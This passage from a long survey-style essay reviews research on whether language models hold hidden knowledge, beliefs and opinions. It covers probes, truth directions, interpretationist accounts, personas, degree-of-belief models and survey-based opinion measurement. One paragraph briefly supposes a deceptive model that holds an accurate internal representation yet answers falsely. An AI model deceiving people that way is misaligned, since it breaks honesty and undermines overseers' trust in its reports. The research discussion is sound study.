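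For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. That share fell to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1% and produced no correct answer in any wording.

How the probe was trained makes this result more convincing. Its positive examples were the model's preferred answers to questions the model got right, and its negative examples were wrong answers sampled at a high temperature. If the probe had simply learned to favour likely answers, an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples would have ranked near the bottom.

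The probe could have learned other shortcuts, though. In the bus example, "Volvo Buses" shares a word with the question, and none of the wrong candidates do. The training data had 500 questions about manufacturers, which may have been enough for the probe to learn that answers sharing a word with the question are usually right. Married couples often share a surname, so a similar rule could help with questions about spouses. But the gap also appeared for authors and record labels, where shared words should help much less.

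Hidden knowledge would be more useful if the model generated the correct answer more often. When Gekhman and colleagues selected the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates wherever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer.

### What models know about people's opinions

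The same question arises for opinions. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026) tested what models know about how 22 demographic groups answer survey questions. This knowledge doesn't reveal the model's own opinions, if it has any. A model may accurately predict how both Protestants and atheists answer a question about religion without sharing either group's view.

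According to the website Paper Notes' summary of *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, each prompt named a group and then asked a multiple-choice question from a Pew Research survey. The researchers compared the group's real answers with the model's probabilities for the options and with predictions from a linear probe trained on survey data. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

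KL = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the share of the group that chose an option, q is the predicted share, and the sum is over all options. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a question. A prediction of 95 to 5 has a divergence of 0.56, and a prediction of 85 to 15 has a divergence of 0.18, about two thirds lower.

Jahanparast and colleagues report that the probe's predictions matched human answers 52% to 66% better than the model's outputs did. An improvement of that size can still leave a prediction 25 percentage points off, as in the example.

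*What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* attributes the gap to the final matrix, which computes the token scores. Probes improved rapidly up to about layer 15 of 32 and then stayed about as accurate through the last layer, so the information reached the final matrix. The researchers also retrained this matrix on survey data and left all the other weights unchanged. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the divergence by 61.8% on questions with two options and 46.4% on questions with three, at least three quarters of the improvement from fine-tuning the model more broadly.

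This is good evidence that a better final step can use information already in the vector. It doesn't show that the model contained everything needed for the better predictions, because the retrained matrix, like the probe, learned from survey results. For example, the matrix could have learned from them how spread out people's answers usually are.

### How much of this is knowledge about groups?

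*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) followed up with Mistral-7B and 169 narrower groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. Predictions from a probe on a single attention head were 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's answers were. A simple baseline that ignored the group in the prompt and predicted the average of other groups' real answers to the same question did better still. For groups defined by age and party, the distance from the survey results was 0.300 for the model's answers, 0.211 for a probe and 0.133 for this baseline.

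The probe was also poor at predicting which groups would agree most with a particular statement. Robbani compared the predicted ranking of the groups on each question with the real one. The correlation was 0.02 to 0.07 for a probe on the whole layer and 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's answers, while a perfect method could have reached more than 0.8. Most of the probe's advantage therefore came from predicting how people in general answer a question.

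The activations contain some information about how groups differ. When Robbani averaged the differences between groups over hundreds of questions, groups with similar opinions tended to have similar activations. The correlations were as high as 0.63 in tests that corrected for choosing the best attention head. But changing the group in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their average error, so the model barely used this information when it answered.

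A different kind of prompt might also close part of the gap that Jahanparast, Hong and Chang found. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked models to write out the percentage of a group that would choose each option. Across 66 countries and regions, these percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88 for agreement with survey results, where 1 is a perfect match. The probabilities the models gave to the option letters scored 0.77 to 0.80.

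The two methods were about equally good at identifying a group's most common answer. The written percentages did better mainly because they spread across the options, as people's opinions do, while the token probabilities concentrated on one or two. Spreading the percentages out can produce a good score without much knowledge of a group. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo-3.1-32B's percentages among the 66 countries and regions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolians' answers being almost evenly spread.

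### Truth probes that fail on new statements

Finding hidden knowledge would be much easier if models represented truth in one consistent way, because a researcher could then train a single probe and apply it to any statement. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on activations to separate true statements from false ones, and it also worked on topics outside its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann challenged this result in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment and found that accuracy fell by about 20% when they negated the statements.

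A probe could fail this way if it learned only to recognise whether two names belong together. It would correctly label "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is in Japan" false, but it would wrongly label "Paris is not in France" true.

When a probe fails on negated statements, the model may still hold the information along another direction. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) therefore trained new probes on each altered set of statements. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Unlike K, AUC compares statements about different facts as well as answers to the same question.

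Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements. Negation didn't lower the AUC of a nonlinear probe, so Haller and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to the trained classifier. But typos, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish did lower the AUC, and the effect of typos and word order grew as the text became less predictable to the model. The AUC fell just as steeply for questions that the model normally answered correctly.

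Haller and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is brittle, but the alterations to the text might instead interfere with retrieval. For example, a typo can split a name into unfamiliar tokens, and the model might then fail to retrieve a fact that its weights still contain. In either case, a truth probe's failure on unusual text is poor evidence that the fact is missing.

### Different directions for different tasks

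Azizian and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven sets of questions. Probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked fairly well on other general-knowledge sets, but probes did much worse when moved between general knowledge, biology and mathematics.

The directions also differed. Their cosine similarity was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks, but above 0.7 for the two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Combining the directions from six tasks didn't give a good direction for the seventh. "Orthogonal" in the paper's title is an exaggeration, since directions with a similarity just below 0.5 are far from perpendicular, but the results are strong evidence against a single direction for correctness.

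One reason may be that these probes detect recall rather than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something from its weights. A wrong answer based on a real association with the subject can involve nearly the same internal processing as a right one. Recall would be a useful sign of correctness for trivia, but not for arithmetic, where most errors come from the calculation.

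A probe may also detect how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used one model's activations while reading a question to predict whether another model would answer it correctly. This worked about as well as using the second model's own activations, because models tend to get the same questions right. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, probes using a model's own activations were about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics.

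This objection affects the ranking test in *Inside-Out* much less. Its K compares answers to the same question, so a probe can't rank them by detecting that the question is hard. Gekhman and colleagues also trained their probe mostly on questions the model could answer, to reduce the chance that it would learn only whether the model knows something.

### Why another study found good transfer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025). They trained probes on simple statements about subjects such as cities and inventors, and the probes then performed better than chance on combinations of statements, multiple-choice questions, trivia and article summaries.

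They attribute the problem with negation to the model's ability. Probes trained on ordinary statements failed on their negations for all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded for four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B. This is compatible with the results of Haller and colleagues, who trained their probes on negated statements, because a weaker model's activations could distinguish true from false negations along a different direction from the one that works for ordinary statements.

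Several differences from the work of Azizian and colleagues help explain the disagreement about transfer:

| | Bao and colleagues | Azizian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | True and false statements supplied by researchers | The model's own right and wrong answers |
| Main probe location | A middle layer | The last layer |
| Main test of transfer | Better than chance | Compared with a probe trained on the same task |
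| Hardest change of task | From simple facts to exam questions, trivia and summaries | Between general knowledge, biology and mathematics |

The probe's training examples probably matter a lot. When researchers supply both the true and the false statement, the probe has to find a difference in how the model processes them. But if the examples are the model's own answers, the wrong ones tend to come from questions that are hard for the model, so a probe can succeed by detecting difficulty or uncertainty. The layer the probe reads probably matters less, because Azizian and colleagues report similar results for activations three quarters of the way through the network.

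The standard for success matters too. A probe with an AUC of 0.6 does better than chance but much worse than a task-specific probe with an AUC of 0.9. Bao and colleagues used their probe to filter answers to trivia questions. It accepted about 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% before filtering. Both studies found that probes transfer between tasks based on general knowledge, and the probe's modest success as a filter doesn't contradict the failures on other tasks.

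### Does a probe read knowledge or add it?

A probe always learns from its labels which differences between activations matter. Bao and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B's weights with random numbers to check whether the labels alone could produce a truth direction. On statements about animals, the AUC of their probes fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The probes therefore depended on something the model had learned, but this control can't determine whether that was truth or a related property, such as how well two names fit together.

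For individual facts, there is a strong case that a probe reads knowledge from the model rather than learning it in training. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions from the probe's training data if they overlapped with the test. A linear probe has only a few thousand weights, and nothing in its training stated who wrote a particular book in the test. If it consistently ranks the right author first, that information must come from the model, except where a shortcut such as a shared word reveals the answer. The labels mainly teach the probe which direction to use, and they contribute little as long as the same direction works for many new facts.

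For opinions, the labels probably add much more. Survey answers have regular patterns, and a probe can learn these from the labels without learning anything about a group from the model. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* tested its probes on new questions, according to its summary, which prevents a probe from memorising the answers but not from learning how surveys usually turn out. Robbani instead left out one group at a time, so the probe's training data could include other groups' answers to the same question. The improvement of 52% to 66% therefore probably overstates how much hidden knowledge the models have about particular groups. Training a second probe on prompts that don't name a group would show how much of the improvement depends on the group.

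### Hidden, or missing the right prompt?

Even when a probe really does read a fact from the activations, a better prompt might have brought it out. The definition in *Inside-Out* requires the internal score to beat every external score, but no experiment can test them all. Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores, using one wording of each question and one prompt for judging answers. They also told the models to reply with only a name, which kept them from writing out any reasoning first.

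Some of the 9% of answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples in *Inside-Out* might appear if the model could first write down related facts. This is a serious possibility because models often fail to recall facts they have encoded, and reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash on EntityQuestions, the dataset that *Inside-Out* drew its questions from. All 1,000 samples used the same prompt, so they show how rarely that prompt produces the answer but don't rule out that another prompt would.

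A direct test would be to retry the questions in that 9% with the methods used for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, such as asking the model to reason or reversing the question. If one works, the model can state the fact, but the original prompt didn't elicit it. If they all fail while the probe still ranks the right answer first, there would be much stronger evidence that the model holds knowledge it can't put into words.

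## What would count as a language model having a belief?

A model can hold knowledge it never states, and can write things that the rest of its behaviour contradicts. Suppose a user asks for a flat-earther's speech, and the model writes, "The Earth is a flat disc, and they have hidden this from you." The user then asks for the shortest route from Santiago to Sydney, and the model answers that it crosses the far south of the Pacific, near Antarctica. That is correct for a globe, but on the usual flat-earth map, centred on the North Pole, a straight line between the two cities crosses the United States.

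The weights encode both the proposition that the Earth is flat and the proposition that it is round, since the model can reproduce what either side says, so encoding a proposition isn't the same as believing it. Writing a proposition isn't the same as asserting it either, because asserting it means presenting it as true. The user asked for a speech in someone else's voice, so the model wasn't asserting that the Earth is a disc, just as an actor doesn't assert the lines of a play. The answer about the route looks more like an assertion.

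But people can assert things they don't believe, and they hold many beliefs they never mention. Someone who believes the Earth is round relies on it when booking a flight or phoning a friend in another time zone. Belief seems to depend on how a proposition guides what someone does, although philosophers have no generally accepted theory of it, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*

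### Beliefs that predict behaviour

According to interpretationism, to have a belief is to behave in a way that the belief explains. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a 2025 definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

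The beliefs and desires have to predict the model's behavior together. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports Goldstein and Lederman's suggestion that a model in a conversation wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursues goals set by the prompt. If we add to these desires the belief that the Earth is round, we can predict both the speech and the route, whereas the belief that it's flat would let us predict only the speech. The interpretationist therefore concludes that the model believes the Earth is round.

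One objection is that this standard counts too many things as having beliefs. We can predict a thermostat's behaviour by assuming that it believes the room is cold and wants it to be warmer. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett reply that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermostat fails this test because a description of its switch explains everything it does.

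A full physical description of a language model would list billions of multiplications, which nobody could use to predict an answer. But a simpler description, that the model repeats what most of its training text says, also predicts its answer about the route from Santiago to Sydney. Attributing a belief to the model improves on this description only if the belief predicts what the model does when there is little text to repeat.

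Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or any particular internal state. That will not satisfy anyone who thinks a belief must be something inside the system. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers more cautiously speaks of "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether a system that we can interpret as having beliefs really has them.

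### Standards for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that researchers should look for beliefs in a model's activations. To learn what people believe, economists can pay them for accurate forecasts. One rule that rewards honesty pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if an event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't, where x is the probability the person states. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely expects to earn 76 cents by saying 60%, but only 67 cents by saying 90%. A model can't collect the money and may not want it. But researchers can read and change a model's activations much more precisely than they can read and change activity in a person's brain.

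Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. One is accuracy, which means that the representation usually marks true statements as true on questions where the model should know the answer. The test has to use settled facts, which rules out claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". But on settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe or being easy to check online, so an accurate probe could be detecting one of those instead.

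Coherence means the marks fit together logically. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same mark as "The dog is to the left of the cup" and the opposite mark from "The cup is not to the right of the dog." Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent representation can't mark both "even" and "odd" as likely.

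Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it generates text. For example, a model might recommend an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers change its activations to mark "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper for cover instead, that is evidence of use.

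A representation that met all four standards would probably mark "The Earth is flat" as false while the model was writing the speech. Reversing that mark should change the route the model gives.

Uniformity is the hardest standard to defend. Truth probes trained on one subject often fail on another, which is evidence against a uniform representation. But a model might track truth in one way for geography and in another for arithmetic, and it's hard to see why it would then have no beliefs about either. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because a representation that changes from subject to subject is of little use to researchers. Uniformity is therefore better as a standard for measuring beliefs than as a condition for having them.

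*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises another objection, that activations can't be labelled as beliefs without looking at behaviour. The standard of use partly answers this. But an honest model and a deceptive one could rely on the same accurate representation and give opposite answers, so researchers also need to know the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that there is no comprehensive test for use. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider evidence from both internal representations and dispositions to act.

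### Playing characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. The flat-earther is one of its characters, and the helpful assistant who gives the route is another. The assistant says that the capital of France is Paris because a knowledgeable assistant would say so. They argue that the simulator behind the characters, made up of the base model and the program that samples from it, has no beliefs of its own.

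They support this with the game of twenty questions. A user tells the model to think of an object without naming it, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one.

The game is good evidence that a model may only appear to have made a choice, but this doesn't generalise well to facts. Training linked France with Paris, but it gave the model no particular object to think of. If the user regenerates the answer about France, it will nearly always be "Paris" again. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write down its object in notes hidden from the user, as models that reason before answering now can.

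Shanahan makes a related argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet we came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped us reproduce. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict the next word.

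Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, answers that the argument was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and was never meant to show that models can't have beliefs. Shanahan thinks the word is most at home when someone says that a pot is full of water, goes to look, and says something different after finding it empty. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't go and look. The word fits better once a system can fetch web pages, run code or control a robot with a camera. This is a much weaker claim than the one about role-play, and it allows that a language model with suitable tools could have beliefs.

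Experiments can help show how deeply playing a role affects a model. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study by Sturgeon, Africa and Black, in which models convincingly played historical figures while their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact. That is what we'd expect if a model writing the flat-earth speech were only pretending. But they also cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a direction separating true claims from false ones depended on the persona the model had adopted. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a brief role may leave the underlying persona in place, while a change of persona affects the model more deeply. If so, the model writing the flat-earth speech is probably playing a brief role rather than adopting a new persona.

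### Who would hold the belief?

If there is a belief that the Earth is round, something must hold it. Millions of conversations can use the same weights at once. In one of them, a user may mention a dog called Biscuit, and the model will refer to Biscuit later in that conversation but not in any other. Beckmann and Butlin compare several possible holders that philosophers have proposed.

| Possible holder | What it is | Main difficulty |
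|---|---|---|
| Model | The architecture and weights | Behaves too differently across conversations to have one set of beliefs |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | One conversation can move between machines, and one machine can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | Its character can change partway through |
| Thread | One conversation, even if the provider switches models | The new model can't use the old one's internal states |
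| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation in which one persona is active | A new persona starts with access to its predecessor's thoughts |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms that produce one persona in every conversation | No memory connects the conversations |

Chalmers favours the thread. Beckmann and Butlin object that switching models replaces everything except the text. In their example, a model has to write a line that rhymes with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Researchers at Anthropic found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If another model took over after "His hunger", it would have to process the text again with its own weights, and might plan to end the line with "habit" instead.

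Beckmann and Butlin argue that this supports the virtual instance, because attention connects the steps of a conversation much more richly than the text does. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the same model can rebuild these numbers almost exactly from the text, so they add little information beyond the text and the weights.

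The two persona views are Beckmann and Butlin's own, motivated by cases such as "Aura", Chalmers's name for a character that claims to be conscious and that some users bring out in long conversations. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen3 32B a conversation of this kind and asked, "Who are you?" It called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then shifted the keys and values stored for its earlier replies towards the ordinary assistant, without changing the text. The model then called itself a "language model" all ten times. The persona evidently persisted partly through attention to the model's earlier activations, at least in this model and this conversation.

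A persona that exists across conversations could hold contradictory beliefs. If one user convinces Aura that a candidate won an election and another convinces it that the same candidate lost, the model-persona believes both. Beckmann and Butlin reply that these beliefs belong to separate branches with different experiences, much as one person can believe different things at different times.

The best choice may depend on the belief. The belief about the Earth's shape comes from training and appears in nearly every conversation, so attributing it to the model or to its usual assistant persona loses little. The belief about Biscuit's name belongs to one conversation. What the flat-earther says belongs, at most, to a character that lasts for one speech.

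### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

If interpretationism is right, whether a model has beliefs is partly an empirical question. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number, a degree of belief, could predict how a model responds to many different requests about the same uncertain fact.

Smolin and Wilder used three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one player. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result. Each domain had 500 cases, and they asked nine models for 16 outputs on every case.

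Three of the outputs were probability judgements, given as a number, as one of five ranges, or as a choice on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were four versions each of three framings: a rule to act above a stated probability, a bet with stated payoffs, and a statement of how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

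Smolin and Wilder assume that a model has a degree of belief z between 0 and 1 for each case. They can't observe z, so they call it a latent variable and infer it from the outputs. For each decision j, the probability P_j of answering yes follows

log(P_j / (1 − P_j)) = α_j + β_j log(z / (1 − z))

The numbers α_j and β_j are the same for every case in a domain. Because β_j must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes yes more likely. The model's stated probability varies around z. In the formula, only z connects the 16 outputs to a case, so z has to account for everything they have in common.

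Suppose a model outputs a 60% probability that a patient has kidney disease, then is offered a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has it and loses 1 point otherwise. The expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so the model should accept. It should accept this bet whenever the probability is above 1/3.

A model that declines this bet may still have a coherent belief. Suppose that, on earlier cases, it usually accepted the bet only when z was above 0.7, with β_j equal to 4. Then α_j is −3.39. At z = 0.6, the formula gives a 15% chance of accepting, so we should expect the model to decline. At z = 0.9, the chance is over 99%. A model that followed the bet's payoffs would have its cutoff at 1/3, and with the same β_j it would accept 99% of the time at z = 0.6. The first model handles the bet badly, but its decisions still follow its degree of belief. If they had no connection with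 z, the formula would not help predict them.

To test this, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases and applied it to others. They inferred z from the three probability judgements and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases with different outputs that the predictions rank correctly. Random guessing would give a concordance of about 0.5.

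Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Letting z be two numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the formula also worked well on a domain and a framing it hadn't been fitted on. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs together.

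Weaker models were also more sensitive to framing. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

These results make it much harder to argue that a capable model's answers depend only on how someone asks. But as Smolin and Wilder say, a sceptic could accept all of them and still deny that z is a belief. A hospital formula that calculated a risk score from a patient's age and weight and compared it with a threshold would do very well on the kidney test. We wouldn't say the formula believes anything, because its arithmetic already explains what it does. The case for attributing beliefs to language models is stronger because the same method works for patients, games and experiments, and nobody has a comparably simple description of how the models reach their answers.

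The prompts also told the models to reason before answering. A model could therefore write "about 60%" and compare that figure with the threshold in the question. To answer consistently, it would still need to reach similar estimates each time, but its consistency might depend on the text it had just written.

Smolin and Wilder tested how reasoning affects the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they generated five pieces of reasoning and asked the model for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. A model can therefore reach different degrees of belief in two conversations, even with the same weights and the same question. This is a reason to attribute some beliefs to a conversation and not to the model as a whole.

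### Why the test doesn't extend to values

Smolin and Wilder tested only questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Their method relies heavily on this restriction. The stated probability gives z a meaningful scale, and the payoffs determine what someone with a given degree of belief ought to do. Because the prompt supplies the goal, researchers can separate a model's beliefs from its goals.

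Values lack these fixed points. Suppose a model rates "Freedom matters more than equality" at 6 out of 10. No later discovery will show whether the statement was true, so nobody can offer a bet on it. There is also no equivalent of the 1/3 threshold for deciding whether a model that gives this rating should support a particular tax. If the model supports the tax, we can't say whether it has been inconsistent or also gives weight to something else, such as poverty, because the goal is now part of what we're trying to measure.

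Researchers could still fit a latent variable to a model's answers about freedom and equality, and it might predict them well. But the variable could reflect a value, a habit of choosing moderate options, or a trained reluctance to take sides. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard doesn't help here, because it requires statements whose truth is settled. So a model's consistency about kidney disease is not evidence that its political answers express opinions.

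### The evidence behind a belief

Even for matters of fact, a degree of belief leaves out how firmly someone holds it. Imagine a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. If every possible chance is equally likely at first, an ideal observer who has seen k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two coin tosses gives an estimated probability of heads of 0.5, and so do 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 0.6 and the second to only 0.512. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (November 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues define a belief's content as the current estimate and its weight as the number of new observations it is worth. For an ideal observer, the weight is the number of tosses already seen.

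Researchers tested whether language models give the same evidence the same weight when it comes in different forms. One prompt listed 64 tosses in order, and another gave only the number of heads and tails. Both prompts should lead to the same belief. They chose cases where a model's estimates after the two prompts differed by at most 0.02, then added the same 16 new tosses to both prompts.

In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the full list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary. Only Qwen3-32B's estimate moved by a similar amount after both, and this similarity disappeared when the researchers asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses instead of the probability of heads on the next toss.

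To calculate the weight, Li and colleagues compared how strongly the final estimate depended on the old tosses and on the new ones:

w = m × a / S

Here m is the number of new tosses, a is how much the estimate changes with the share of heads in the old evidence, and S is how much it changes with the share in the new evidence. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. Across nine models, w ranged from 20 to 53 for the list of 64 tosses and from 9 to 151 for the summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, had values of w no closer to 64 than the smallest model's.

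Li and colleagues suggest that the models work out a new estimate from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping track of how much evidence they have. In line with this, three models that wrote out the counts while reasoning gave both forms of the evidence a weight of 58 to 67. The researchers also steered two 8-billion-parameter models by adding a vector that shifted the predicted chance of heads as a different list of tosses would have. Sixteen new tosses removed most of the shift, but an unrelated passage of the same length left it in place.

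Smaller models didn't even have a single estimate. In Llama 3.1 8B, a list of 64 tosses had a large effect on the probability of heads as the next word but almost none on the estimate the model stated when asked. Telling the model the coin's rate had a large effect on the stated estimate but almost none on the next-word probability. So "the model believes heads is 55% likely" can be true by one of these measures and false by the other. This doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder, who also found weaker models less coherent and who let every model reason before answering.

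The accounts of belief considered so far barely address how beliefs respond to new evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, and Smolin and Wilder infer a degree of belief without presenting new evidence about the case. Yet Shanahan takes changing one's mind after looking in the pot to be the central use of the word "belief". Two models could both answer that the Earth is round and give the same route to Sydney, even if one of them would reverse its answer about the Earth's shape after a single confident message from a flat-earther.

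Li and colleagues studied only beliefs that came from the prompt or from steering. A model can't reread the evidence for what it learned in training, as it can a list of tosses in its prompt, so their results don't show how firmly the weights hold a fact. A researcher could test this by giving a model increasing contrary evidence about the Earth's shape and seeing when the route changes, as long as the prompt made clear that the model was no longer writing a speech.

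## Do questionnaire answers show a model's opinions?

Researchers usually study a model's political views and values by giving it surveys written for people. One of the best known is the Political Compass Test, in which people rate how strongly they agree with 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed". If a model picks "Disagree", that answer results from both its weights and the prompt. Before calling it the model's opinion, we would want the model to answer the same way when the question is asked differently, and some sign that the view affects what else the model does.

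### Comparing a model with the public

Much of the later work follows the approach that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues took in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability of each option letter as the next token, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. If the only options besides refusing are "A", with a probability of 0.3, and "B", with 0.1, the model's "opinion distribution" is 75% A and 25% B.

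They compared these distributions with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. Because options such as "A great deal" and "Not at all" have a natural order, they numbered them and used the Wasserstein distance W, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other. For N options,

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

averaged over all questions. Suppose there are four options and everyone in a group answers "A great deal". A model that always picks the second option scores 0.67, and one that always picks the last scores 0.

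On most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people than base models did. One of them, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. These models were generally liberal but expressed conservative views on religion. Santurkar and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't think the models have opinions of their own, only that the models reflect the opinions of the people who helped shape them.

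These models are now outdated, but their scores show a weakness in the method. The base model ada scored between 0.79 and 0.82 with every ideological group, from very conservative to very liberal, while the much more capable text-davinci-003 scored between 0.66 and 0.72. Ada probably didn't represent every group's politics better. A model can score well by spreading its answers evenly across the options. If a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options, a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.83, while a model that always gives the group's most common answer scores 0.67.

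### A preference for the letter A

The order of the options can also decide the result. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey about matters such as health insurance and employment. All the models had a substantial tendency to pick whichever option was labelled "A". To measure it, the researchers averaged the probability of "A" over different orders of the options and subtracted what an unbiased model would give:

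A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

where k is the number of options. Here is an invented example with two options.

| Order of the options | P("A") | P("B") | Probability of "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is "agree", B is "disagree" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| A is "disagree", B is "agree" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The A-bias is 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15. A researcher who tried only the first order would report that the model agrees, and one who tried only the second would report that it disagrees. Averaging over both orders cancels the preference for the letter A and leaves weak agreement. Three options have six orders and five have 120, so averaging over every order takes many more prompts.

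Averaging over both answer orders can also hide a weak preference. Suppose a model would choose "agree" 62% of the time if the letters had no effect, but it is strongly biased toward "A". It might then choose "agree" 97% of the time when that option is labelled "A" and 8% of the time when it is labelled "B", for an average of only about 52%.

After the correction, the base models' answers were close to evenly split on almost every question, regardless of the models' size or training data. People's answers to the census questions vary much more. For example, most people answer "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. On average, the models' answers were no closer to the census results than to an even split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that models seem to represent some groups better mainly because those groups' own answers are more evenly spread. Santurkar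 and colleagues had checked that their results held when they reordered the options, but reordering doesn't remove this second problem.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), changing the order of the options affected Llama 2 7B's answers much more than adding typos did, and switching between "allow" and "forbid" affected them even more.

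### Choosing an option and writing an answer

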